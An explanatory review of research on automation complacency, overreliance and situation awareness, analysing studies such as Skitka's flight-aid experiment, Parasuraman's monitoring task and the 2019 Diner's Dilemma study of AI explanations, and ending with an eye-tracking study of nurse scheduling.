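# Automation complacency and over-trust in AI advice: how explanations affect users' situation awareness

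## Complacency, trust and situation awareness: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system, or the task it handles, less than the system's reliability warrants. For example, a driver's navigation app might tell her to leave the motorway at the next exit because an accident two miles ahead has added 25 minutes to her usual route. She can take the exit, or she can first look at the traffic in front of her or remember that the side road floods after heavy rain. The app's explanation might help her judge the advice by giving her something to look for, but it might also make her feel that the advice has already been checked.

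Researchers in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines, began studying complacency because of aviation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) note in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* that by 1976 NASA's incident reporting system had a code for complacency, defined as self-satisfaction that lets vigilance slip, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well with the system. The same concern now applies to AI advisors, many of which give reasons for their recommendations so that people can tell good advice from bad. Yet in a 2019 experiment with a decision game, explanations were associated with lower awareness of the game among the players who said they knew it best, which the researchers interpreted as a symptom of over-trust and complacency. Whether they were right depends partly on what those terms mean and what an experimenter has to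 observe before using them.

### Situation awareness and the freeze test

Situation awareness means knowing what is present in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The division into three levels comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who called them perception, comprehension and projection. The driver perceives brake lights ahead and rain on the windscreen. She comprehends that a queue is forming and that the side road may be under water. She projects when she would reach the airport by either road. Each level leans on the one below it, so a driver who never noticed the rain will not foresee the flood, though she could notice everything and still draw the wrong conclusion. (A later model of how much an advisor should disclose builds on the same levels.)

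A person can have the lowest level of situation awareness, perception, and lack the next, comprehension. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) applies Endsley's definition to people whose work has shifted from producing text or code to evaluating what a machine produced. Some programmers in the studies it reviews had trouble debugging generated code because they had no intuition about where the bug might be. They could see every line but lacked the understanding that comes from having written it. However, this evidence consists largely of what users told interviewers, and people are poor judges of their own awareness because they don't know what they have missed.

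Endsley addressed that problem with a test called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While a participant works on a simulated task, the experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the display and asks her about the state of the task at that instant. A driver in a simulator might have to say which lane the lorry was in (perception), whether the gap to the car in front was safe at her speed (comprehension), and whether she would have needed to brake within the next half minute (projection). The simulation then resumes, and the experimenter checks her answers against the computer's record. Her score is the share she got right, often broken down by level.

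The experimenter stops the task without warning so that the user cannot prepare, and hides the display because otherwise the test would measure how fast she can read a screen. But a freeze test depends on memory as well as awareness. A user who remembers little because she knows exactly where to look will lose points, and the experimenter cannot tell from the score alone whether she knew where to look or had no idea what was going on.

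Experimenters also cannot skip the questions and infer awareness from good decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. A person could therefore perform well with little awareness, as when a driver follows an excellent navigation app and arrives on time without knowing where she has been.

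### What an observer would have to see

Five other terms turn up in this research, often in place of one another. They differ most clearly in the evidence each would need.

| Term | Meaning | What would show it in the driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checking an automated system, or the task it handles, less than its reliability warrants | How often she looks at the road and the signs, set against how often the app errs and what an error costs her |
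| Automation bias | Using automated advice as a substitute for one's own search for and weighing of information | She ignores traffic she can plainly see, and would have used it had there been no app |
| Overreliance | Accepting AI advice that is wrong | She takes the exit on a day when the motorway was faster |
| Trust | A user's reported belief that the advisor can be depended on | Her answers to a questionnaire |
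| Adherence | The share of decisions in which the user's choice matches the advice | The number of recommendations she follows out of every hundred |

Trust is the only one of the five that is based on what the user reports. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as an action, not a feeling or attitude, and point out that people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or effort. The driver may think the app is mediocre but follow it because she is late. Their definition also includes handing over a decision that the user should have made. This is harder to score in an experiment than accepting a wrong answer, because someone must first determine which decisions users should make themselves.

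Adherence is the easiest of the five to count, but it can be very misleading. Suppose an advisor is right 90 times in 100. One user follows the 90 correct recommendations and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another rejects 10 of the correct ones and follows all 10 wrong ones. Both have an adherence of 90%, although the first user never over-relied and the second did so whenever the advisor was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point about agreement measures in general: agreement with an AI does not show whether the user was right to agree, or whether the advice influenced her, since she might have made the same choice alone. Most of the 22 experiments in the review therefore used a multi-step procedure, usually one in which the user decides, sees the advice and then decides again, so that any change of mind is visible. The participants in 20 of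 the 22 were novices, so the findings may not apply to professionals.

Overreliance does not establish complacency either. The driver may have checked the road carefully, seen a queue that cleared a minute later, and so taken the wrong exit. Complacency without overreliance is harder to spot, because someone who never checks anything shows no overreliance as long as the advice stays correct. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) list several overlapping labels from the literature, including "automation dependence" and computer-induced "confirmation bias", and argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation for errors that may come from complicated judgement under uncertainty.

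### Missing a problem and following wrong advice

An automated aid can lead people into two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when the aid fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. A commission error occurs when the aid recommends the wrong action and the person carries it out, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts the advice. For example, a driver makes an omission error if her navigation app doesn't warn her of a closed road and she drives past the sign announcing the closure. She makes a commission error if the app directs her down that road and she turns into it.

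Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that every other instrument was always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action for another six.

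Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although they could have caught each one by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability but kept following it when it was wrong. The aid announced 94% of events, but on the questionnaire students put the figure at about 81%. Its directives were also 94% correct, and students estimated about 82%. Their reported trust clearly didn't match their behaviour, so a study that measured only trust would have found mild scepticism and missed the over-reliance.

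Students with the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid worked properly. An aid can often cause errors when it fails and still prevent more harm than it causes. Whether it does depends on how often it fails and how much worse those errors are than ordinary slips. In this experiment, every event counted the same.

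### The monitoring experiment

The first laboratory evidence that complacency harms performance came from a task that involved no advice. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer across two experiments. A 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues details the main experiment, which had 24 participants. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in the aircraft's tanks by hand, while a computer routine monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults.

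When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press the right key. For half the participants, the routine's reliability was constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block or 9 of the 16 (56.25%) in every block. For the other half, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

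The researchers expected the routine with constant reliability to do more harm. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that a person forms on first encountering a device and reinforces each time it behaves the same way. They reasoned that a routine whose reliability kept changing should prevent the attitude from becoming fixed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven, as expected, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults that the routine missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. Both groups had detected faults at similarly high rates when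 they did the whole job by hand, so a difference in skill does not explain the gap.

In the other experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the faults the automation missed very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. If constant reliability were enough to persuade people that all was well, they should have neglected the gauges in this experiment too.

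That result is central to the account of complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People don't have to be contented or lazy for this to happen. If they neglect a joystick task, their performance suffers within a second or so. When an automated gauge has looked fine for ten minutes, most glances at it reveal nothing new, so people check it less often and can miss a fault that begins and ends between glances. Parasuraman and Manzey extend the account to automation bias, in which people neglect other evidence they could have consulted before accepting a recommendation. In this account, trust is one of the influences on where people direct their attention.

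Still, two features of the experiment weaken the case for calling this behavior "complacency". The researchers counted detected faults but did not record where people looked, so they could only infer from missed faults that participants rarely checked the gauges. They had also told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks because the gauges were automated, while warning them that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Participants who spent most of the session on the joystick and the fuel were therefore partly following instructions.

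### When rare checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a general version of this objection in 2000. They argued that missing a signal does not prove a person was complacent, because even the best possible schedule of checking lets some signals through. In the simulation, a missed fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who checked the gauges every twenty seconds would have overlooked about half of such faults, even if she kept strictly to her schedule. Twenty seconds might have been the right interval, since she also had a joystick and a fuel system to manage. To call her complacent, an experimenter must work out the best rate of checking for her circumstances and show that she checked less often. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame the word implies. *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as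 writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

For advice that arrives one recommendation at a time, a simple rule gives the benchmark. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of checking it in time and effort. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation causes a loss (*L*) of 100, and checking a recommendation causes a loss (*c*) of 3. If the advisor errs 5% of the time, accepting a recommendation unchecked has an expected loss of 5, so checking is worthwhile. If it errs 2% of the time, the expected loss is 2, so checking loses more than it saves. The break-even error rate is *c* / *L*, here 3%. A user who accepts everything unchecked is therefore complacent with the 5% advisor but not with the 2% advisor, even though she will eventually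 accept a wrong recommendation from the 2% advisor and an observer will record overreliance.

The rule assumes that a check always exposes the error. If it does so only half the time, the benefit halves, and at a 5% error rate the user would spend 3 to save 2.5. A poor check may not be worth making even when the advice is fairly unreliable, so a low rate of checking can mean that the system made checking useless. This is one way to interpret the remark about poor design.

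The rule also treats every recommendation alike, which no user should do. An advisor that errs 2% of the time overall might err 20% of the time on unusual cases, where a check at a cost of 3 is well worthwhile. Alberdi and colleagues make a similar point when they say that a person's use of computer help depends on the details of the individual case. Applying the rule also requires an estimate of *p*, and a user who never checks gets very little evidence about it. Tan et al. describe automation whose reliability declines without any signal, leaving operators to infer the change from sparse and partly random errors while they carry on with the task. An occasional check can be worth making even when the arithmetic doesn't justify it, because it keeps the estimate of *p* up to date.

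By this standard, the students in Skitka's classic experiment seem to have shown either complacency or automation bias. They believed that the aid's directives were wrong about 18% of the time, so by their own estimate a check was worthwhile unless the effort it took outweighed 18% of the harm from an error. Checking only required looking at a gauge on the same screen. Some students may have seen the gauge and discounted it, which would be automation bias rather than complacency. In their defence, they also had a continuous joystick task, which a glance elsewhere would have disturbed.

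The monitoring experiment is harder to judge. When the routine caught 87.5% of faults, it left two per block to the participant. Each lasted ten seconds at most, so a glance at a random moment would have found one at most 3.3% of the time (20 seconds in every 600). When the routine caught 56.25%, it left seven, and the chance rose to at most 11.7%. Using the values from the example above, a glance is barely worthwhile at the lower chance and clearly worthwhile at the higher one. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in detection between people with the two constant routines. This could mean that participants failed to adjust their monitoring to the routine they had, but with about six people in each subgroup, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

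It could also be no failure at all. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to the way participants in this kind of simulation divide their attention, and derives the strategy with the lowest penalty. That strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty from monitoring than they needed to. But they monitored more efficiently over time, whereas complacency should make monitoring less efficient. The disagreement depends on the penalties one assigns to a missed fault and to a second away from the joystick, and the instructions described in the 1992 report don't specify either.

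The same arithmetic shows how an advisor's explanations could help or harm. If the navigation app displays a live picture of the blocked lane, checking takes less effort, so *c* falls and some checks become worthwhile that weren't before. If it displays only a fluent sentence about an accident, the driver may lower her estimate of *p* even though the app errs as often as before. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and the sentence lowers her estimate to 2%. If the loss from an error is 100 and *c* is 3, she will stop checking, which is reasonable given her estimate, but she will lose an average of 2 more per recommendation than if she had kept checking.

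## The Diner's Dilemma experiment: explanations and reduced awareness in confident players

In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) analysed data from 529 people who played an online game about splitting a restaurant bill. An AI advisor on the screen gave all of them advice, and about half could also see a chart of the reasoning behind it. Confident players who could see the chart were less aware of the game than those who could not. The researchers, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, had predicted the opposite.

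The researchers also gave more than one reason why awareness fell, and the reasons don't fit together well. Choosing between them depends on fairly small details of the game, especially what the chart showed and which questions were on the awareness test.

### The game

In each round, the player and two co-diners order either a hotdog or a lobster and split the bill equally. A hotdog costs $10 and has a quality of 200, while a lobster costs $30 and has a quality of 400. In *A study of dynamic information display and decision-making in abstract trust games*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2018) had chosen these numbers for an earlier experiment because people could divide them in their heads.

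The player's score for the round is the quality of her own dish divided by her share of the bill. If all three order hotdogs, she pays $10 and scores 200 / 10 = 20. If she alone orders lobster, the bill is $50, her share is $16.67, and she scores 400 / 16.67 = 24. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

| | Player orders hotdog | Player orders lobster |
|---|---|---|
| Both co-diners order hotdog | 20 | 24 |
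| One co-diner orders hotdog | 12 | 17.14 |
| Neither orders hotdog | 8.57 | 13.33 |

Lobster scores higher in every row, so it is the best choice for anyone who will eat there only once. But if all three diners order lobster, they score 13.33 each, compared with 20 each if they all order hotdogs. This makes the game a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates.

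Repeating the game changes what the player should order, because her co-diners were simple programs that mostly copied her previous order, a strategy called tit-for-tat. If they had copied her perfectly, a player who always ordered hotdogs would have earned 20 points a round and one who always ordered lobster would have earned 13.33. But the researchers made the copying imperfect. Co-diners sometimes answered a hotdog with a lobster, called betrayal, or a lobster with a hotdog, called forgiveness. Ordering hotdogs is pointless if betrayal is frequent enough, while a player loses few points by ordering lobster if forgiveness is. To choose well, she had to work out how often her co-diners did each.

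Everyone played three games, 173 rounds in all, without knowing how long each would last. In the first game the co-diners betrayed often, so lobster was the better order. In the second they betrayed less and forgave a little, so hotdog was better. In the third they forgave nearly everything, and lobster was better again.

### How the advisor chose a dish

The advisor, called the Dining Guru, estimated the co-diners' habits from the rounds so far. For example, if a co-diner had responded to 13 of the player's 20 hotdog orders by ordering a hotdog, the advisor would estimate a 65% chance of that response. The advisor then compared the average score the player could expect from each dish in future rounds and recommended the dish with the higher average.

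Let *h* be the chance that a co-diner answers a hotdog with a hotdog, and *f* the chance that it answers a lobster with a hotdog. Assume that both co-diners have the same rates and act independently, which is reasonable here because each reacted only to the player. The expected scores per round are then:

Hotdog = *h*² × 20 + 2*h*(1 − *h*) × 12 + (1 − *h*)² × 8.57

Lobster = *f*² × 24 + 2*f*(1 − *f*) × 17.14 + (1 − *f*)² × 13.33

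Suppose *h* is 65% and *f* is 10%. Both co-diners answer a hotdog with a hotdog 42.25% of the time, exactly one does so 45.5% of the time, and neither does so 12.25% of the time. Hotdog is therefore worth about 14.96 (0.4225 × 20 + 0.455 × 12 + 0.1225 × 8.57). Lobster is worth about 14.12 (0.01 × 24 + 0.18 × 17.14 + 0.81 × 13.33), so the advisor recommends hotdog.

The formula also offers a check on the independence assumption. If the co-diners never forgive, the formula gives a break-even point between the two dishes of about 48.3% betrayal, close to the 48.35% that Schaffer and colleagues reported in their 2018 study.

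The margin in the example is only 0.84 points a round, so a small error can change the advice. If the advisor misreads 65% as 40%, its estimate for hotdog falls to about 12.05 and it recommends lobster. Any reading below about 58% would also lead it to recommend lobster, so an error of about seven percentage points is enough.

The researchers made the advisor err in just this way. In the weak-error version, they shifted its estimates at random by up to 25 points in either direction, so that a true rate of 65% could become anything from 40% to 90%. In the full-error version, they shifted them by up to 50 points, and the advice changed almost every round. They also ran a version without added errors. Simulations showed how often each version recommended the better dish, which the researchers compared with how often the players chose it:

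| Game | Better dish | Advisor, no added error | Advisor, weak error | Advisor, full error | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lobster | 92% | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| 2 | Hotdog | 65% | 62% | 56% | 46% |
| 3 | Lobster | 79% | 69% | 60% | 62% |
| All | | 78% | 68% | 60% | 59% |

Even the version of the advisor without added errors was often wrong, mostly in early rounds, when it had little information. Still, the average player would have done at least as well by following any version throughout. In the second game, the players did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

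### The chart, the sliders and the 12 conditions

Players saw a recommendation only if they chose to move the mouse over the advisor. The researchers told them that its advice might not be the best and that following it was up to them.

The explanation was a bar chart of the expected points per round for each dish. The researchers placed it directly above the recommendation so that players would notice it. In the example above, a player would have seen one bar at 14.96 and another at 14.12, with the advice to order hotdog underneath. Because the chart accurately showed the advisor's calculation, a player could also detect the advisor's errors by noticing that the bars jumped around for no good reason.

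The researchers also varied how much the player had to do. One version of the advisor estimated the co-diners' habits automatically. In the other, the player entered those estimates with sliders, and the advisor did only the arithmetic. With explanations on, the slider version also included a short text on how the co-diners' habits affected the expected score. The researchers hoped that using the sliders would make players more aware of the game.

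The experiment had 12 conditions, combining two levels of explanation, two of automation and three of error. Each player experienced only one condition, and each condition had between 42 and 52 players.

All players had the same information about the game. A panel at the bottom of the screen listed who had ordered what in earlier rounds and how often each co-diner had reciprocated the player's order. As the team later noted, the advisor only summarised information that players could already find there.

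### What the awareness test asked

Partway through the second game, the program hid the display and asked the player to set five sliders between 0% and 100%. She used one to estimate how often she had been ordering hotdog, and the other four to estimate how often each co-diner answered her hotdogs with a hotdog and her lobsters with a lobster. With the rates in the example, the right answers for each co-diner would have been 65% and 90%. The researchers added up her five errors and reversed the scale, so a higher score meant better awareness.

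This was a freeze test like Endsley's, but it covered only rates in the game so far. None of its five questions was about which dish would score better from then on, although that was what a player most needed to know.

A player's score also depended on what she had ordered. If she had ordered almost nothing but lobster in that game, she would have had very little chance to see how her co-diners responded when she ordered a hotdog. She would have had to guess at two of the five answers even if she had watched every round closely.

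Before the game, players rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they were familiar with abstract trust games, the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game, a related problem about contributing to a shared pot. After the training rounds, the researchers measured expertise with an 11-question quiz on the rules, the prices and the best order in a few given situations. Players who claimed more familiarity did worse on the quiz, so the researchers took claimed familiarity as a sign of overconfidence. That inference is contestable because a person can know of a game without thinking she is good at it.

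### The results

Explanations had no significant effect on awareness among the players as a whole, but their effect depended on claimed familiarity. The term combining familiarity with the presence of an explanation had a coefficient of β = −0.115, so awareness fell by 0.115 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in that term. When the researchers divided the players into quartiles by familiarity, they found a significant drop in awareness only in the top quartile, which had 50 players without explanations and 68 with them.

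This effect is small, accounting for only about 1% of the differences in awareness between players (0.115 squared is 0.013), assuming the term doesn't overlap with the other predictors. All the predictors together accounted for about 10%. The drop within the top quartile must have been larger, because with groups of 50 and 68 a difference needs to be roughly 0.37 standard deviations to reach significance. But when groups are this small, differences that reach significance tend to be overestimates.

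The groups were oddly uneven, too. Of the players without explanations, 35% were in the lowest familiarity quartile and 19% in the highest. Of those with explanations, about 25% were in each. Players reported their familiarity before they saw the advisor, so the explanations can't have changed their answers, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 7% of the time. It may well mean nothing. However, 867 people began the study and only 551 finished, so the players who stayed may have differed between conditions. (The researchers suspected that many of the dropouts were bots.)

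Explanations raised adherence from about 30% to about 40% among players in the lowest quartile of self-reported familiarity with the game, and these players' awareness did not fall significantly. In the other three quartiles, explanations had no significant effect on adherence.

Players who claimed more familiarity also reported more trust in the advisor (β = 0.241) but followed it less (β = −0.289). They consulted it less often and made slightly fewer good choices. The researchers suggested that these players might have been polite about the advisor in the questionnaire, or might have thought it was good but they were better.

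In *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019), a U.S. Army press release about the study, James Schaffer said that two-thirds of human decisions "disagreed with the AI". That figure seems to come from the average adherence of 33%. But a player choosing at random between the two dishes would match the advice about half the time, so 33% is too low to represent players who looked at the advice and made up their own minds.

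The likely reason is in a later analysis of the same 529 players, *Quantitative Modeling of Dynamic Human-Agent Cognition* (Schaffer, Humann and colleagues, 2020). Players who never opened the advisor received an adherence score of zero, and on average players interacted with it 25 times in 173 rounds. Many of the decisions counted as disagreeing with the advice must have come from people who hadn't seen any. The rise in the lowest quartile could also mean that explanations got more people to open the advisor, not that the reasons convinced them.

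### Three readings of the drop in awareness

In their abstract, Schaffer and colleagues wrote that explanations led to automation bias in players who were more familiar with the game. Schaffer called the reduced awareness "a symptom of over-trusting and complacency" in the press release, but in the paper's discussion section the researchers named information overload as the most likely cause. Unlike a complacent player, who doesn't look at the game because she thinks all is well, an overloaded player tries to follow it and can't.

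A third possibility, inferred from the design and not proposed by the researchers, is that the chart gave players less need to keep track of their co-diners' habits. It condensed those habits into two numbers, the expected score for each dish, but four of the five test questions were about the habits themselves.

Each reading predicts something besides a lower awareness score:

| Reading | Why awareness falls | What else should be true |
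|---|---|---|
| Over-trust and complacency | The player thinks the advisor has the game in hand and stops watching | Explanations raise trust, and usually adherence, in the affected group, including when the advice is wrong |
| Information overload | The chart takes attention that the player needs for the game | Players with explanations find the game harder to follow, less skilled players lose the most, and sliders make the drop larger |
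| Substitution | The chart does the job for which the player needed the rates | Only knowledge of the rates suffers, choices are as good as before or better, and sliders make the drop smaller |

Over-trust has the least support as an explanation for the reduced awareness. Adherence to the advice did not rise in the affected group, as the U.S. Army acknowledged in its release, and the researchers found that explanations did not improve trust. Players who claimed familiarity did report more trust than others, but they did so with or without the chart, so their trust can't explain why those with the chart were less aware. Automation bias fits even worse, since the affected players used the advice less than anyone else.

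Players who followed the advisor less were less aware of the game, although the researchers had expected them to be more aware. They suggested that able players kept better track of the game and could therefore tell that the advice was good.

A weaker version of the complacency reading is still possible. A player might stop watching her co-diners because an advisor with a chart seems to be tracking them, then order lobster anyway because she feels like it. Even then, it is hard to say that much checking was warranted. Players received a flat $3, and in the example above a player who chooses the wrong dish loses 0.84 points a round. In the rule that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, *L* was therefore close to zero. Players spent an average of 15 minutes and 30 seconds on all three games, or a little over five seconds a round. Both groups had the same stakes, so the low stakes don't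 explain the difference between them, but they do make any negligence less serious. The researchers noted that people might behave differently if more depended on their choices.

The experiment did produce something closer to automation bias, but explanations didn't cause it. Players with the slider version followed the advisor less when it made errors, while players with the automatic version did not. In their 2020 analysis, Schaffer and colleagues concluded that explanations might reduce automation bias by drawing attention to flaws in the advice. But players who had both explanations and an error-prone advisor made fewer good choices, apparently because they noticed its errors and came to under-trust it, rejecting advice that was still at least as good as their own judgement.

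The case for information overload is somewhat better but rests on little evidence. After the game, the researchers asked players whether they had found it hard to keep track of all the information, got lost or felt frustrated. They wrote in the 2019 paper, without giving figures, that players who reported more of these problems had lower awareness. But this correlation would fit nearly any explanation, since a player who has lost track of the game for whatever reason is likely to say so.

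The 2020 analysis suggests that explanations alone did not raise cognitive load. The sliders raised it, but only when combined with explanations. Since about half of the players with explanations also had sliders, overload in that half could in principle have caused the whole drop in awareness, but nobody has reported whether it did.

The overload hypothesis also has to account for why explanations reduced awareness only in players who claimed familiarity. The researchers argued that people who overrate themselves may have lower cognitive ability and so become overloaded sooner. If so, explanations should also have done more harm to players who scored badly on the expertise quiz. The researchers tested for this too, but the only significant interaction they reported was with claimed familiarity.

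Their earlier work on the same game doesn't support the overload explanation either. In the 2018 study, 901 people played without an advisor, using one of three displays. The simplest showed only the current round and the last one. The second added a history of past orders, and the third added a calculator in which players could enter guesses about their co-diners and see the expected points for each dish. Across these three displays, awareness rose as more information was shown. At the first of two freezes, players answered an average of 3.5 of eight questions correctly with the simplest display, 3.86 with the history and 4.02 with both the history and the calculator.

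The same results give the substitution reading some support, because the 2018 test included questions about strategy as well as questions about rates. The calculator is also quite similar to the later advisor's sliders and chart. This is how often players answered three of the questions correctly at the first freeze:

| Question | Simplest display | With history | With history and calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
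| How often has the second player ordered hotdog? | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| How often has the third player ordered hotdog? | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| What can you expect if you order hotdog from now on? | 49% | 57% | 61% |

With the calculator, players knew more about what to expect from a hotdog and, if anything, slightly less about how often their co-diners had been ordering it. Differences of two points could easily be due to chance, and Schaffer and colleagues did not test them separately, but substitution predicts this pattern. In 2019 the researchers asked only about rates, so they could have recorded a loss of awareness in players who understood their options well.

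The 2020 analysis is also consistent with this. Explanations had a direct positive effect on how often players chose the better dish, and the team took this to mean that the chart had helped players understand the game. In *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) drew a less positive conclusion from the same players' scores on the rules quiz. But the effect on dish choice was an average over all players. If explanations led to worse choices in the top familiarity quartile, substitution would be hard to defend there.

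Substitution is also hard to reconcile with the adherence results. The advisor always recommended the dish with the taller bar, so players who used the chart to choose would have followed the advice more often, but the affected players did not. Perhaps knowing that they could look up the answer reduced their need to remember the rates without making them follow the advice. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the effect appeared only in players who claimed to know the game.

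Another problem for all three readings is that the players whose awareness fell belonged to the group that consulted the advisor least. Players who rarely open a chart are unlikely to be overloaded or reassured by it, or to rely on it instead of their own memory. Use of the advisor varied widely (the standard deviation was 34 consultations, against an average of 25), so a few heavy users in the top quartile might account for the drop. The researchers could have checked this by comparing awareness scores with the number of times each player had opened the advisor before the freeze, but they reported no such comparison.

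Substitution seems slightly more plausible than overload, and both seem more plausible than over-trust. This ranking is tentative because it rests on one awareness test in one game. In 2018 the team had frozen the game twice to test awareness, and scores rose significantly between the two tests, so a single test is an imperfect guide to a player's awareness over the whole session.

### Would making players interact with the advisor help?

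Schaffer and colleagues suggested that designers could limit the harm to confident users by requiring them to interact with the advisor, as the slider version did. The evidence for this is weak, because the interaction they found between automation and explanation (*p* = 0.029) was not significant after their correction for multiple tests, and they didn't specify which outcome it affected.

The correction matters because the researchers tested 29 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by *p*-value and applies stricter thresholds to smaller *p*-values. Under this procedure, a result with a *p*-value of 0.029 could have passed only if at least 17 of the 29 had passed.

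Awareness was about a tenth of a standard deviation lower with the automatic version than with the slider version, and this difference survived the correction, which makes it firmer evidence for sliders. However, it applied to players in general. To support the remedy, the researchers would have needed to show that explanations reduced awareness less in confident players with sliders than in those without. That comparison would also help to separate the two readings, since sliders should make the drop larger if the cause is overload and smaller if it is substitution. But only 68 players in the top quartile had explanations, about 34 for each version of the advisor, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

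According to the 2020 analysis, players with the slider version consulted the advisor less, followed it less and made worse choices as a result. Schaffer and colleagues thought this might be a usability problem, because the sliders took much more effort than the automatic version and there was no sign that they helped players understand the game or the advisor. The sliders also failed to attract confident players, who if anything used the slider version even less than the automatic one, although that difference was not significant.

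## How reading an explanation takes attention from the task

An explanation takes time to read, and a person reading one is not looking at anything else. She has less time left for the rest of the display and may miss a change there while she reads. This happens whether or not she trusts the advisor or feels overloaded.

Suppose a driver's navigation app shows her a sentence about why she should leave the motorway, and she needs ten seconds to read it. A road sign ahead is legible for four seconds. She misses the sign completely only if it comes into view and disappears again while she is reading, so it has to come into view during the first six of her ten seconds. If it is equally likely to appear at any moment in a given minute, the chance of that is 6 in 60, or 10%. More generally, for an event that is visible for *d* seconds, an unbroken look away of *r* seconds and a period of *T* seconds:

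Chance of missing the event = (*r* − *d*) / *T*

The formula holds when *r* is longer than *d*; otherwise the chance is zero. If the driver reads the sentence in two five-second glances, her chance of missing the sign falls to 2 × (5 − 4) / 60, or about 3.3%. With four 2.5-second glances it falls to zero, although she still spends ten seconds reading. The risk therefore depends on the length of each glance as well as the total. The real risk is higher than these figures because the formula assumes that she watches the road perfectly the rest of the time and can take in a sign from the briefest glimpse.

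### When looking away costs something

Reading an explanation doesn't reduce a user's awareness of the task if the information she needs stays available and she has time to return to it. A radiologist who spends ten seconds on an explanation can go back to an unchanged X-ray and, if nobody is hurrying her, study it for as long as she otherwise would have. Under a deadline, the time she spends reading leaves less for something else, even if the display doesn't change. The overload interpretation of the Diner's Dilemma result depends on this kind of competition for attention, but past orders stayed on the screen in that game, so a player who looked away could catch up.

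The position of the explanation also affects how much attention it takes from the task. If the app marks the reason for its advice on a live picture of the road, the driver can read it while watching the traffic. If the reason is in a separate panel, she has to choose which to look at.

Eye-tracking studies often report the share of viewing time that each part of a screen received. A fall in that share shows a loss of attention only if the viewing time in seconds also falls. Suppose a driver looks at the road for 80 seconds and at an app for 20, so the road gets 80% of her viewing time. If she then spends another 20 seconds reading an explanation while the car is parked, the road's share drops to 67%, although she watched the road for just as long.

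### Where planners looked in the nurse-scheduling study

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded the eye movements of 16 staff at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who regularly draw up shift plans, and four were nurses. The participants worked on a shift plan for a fictional ward of 22 nurses, accepting or declining six changes suggested by an AI advisor, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift.

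Everyone did this twice, with two versions of the advice in random order. One version listed only the suggested changes, and the other added a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The researchers divided the screen into three areas: the advice (including any reasons), a list of scheduling rules that the plan broke, and the plan itself.

When the screen showed reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both changes were significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.037 and *p* = 0.020). The share spent on the rule violations did not change significantly.

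The average times suggest that this was more than the arithmetic of shares:

| Screen area | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 28.3 seconds | 42.3 seconds |
| Rule violations | 10.5 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| Shift plan | 123.7 seconds | 103.8 seconds |
| Total | 162.5 seconds | 161.7 seconds |

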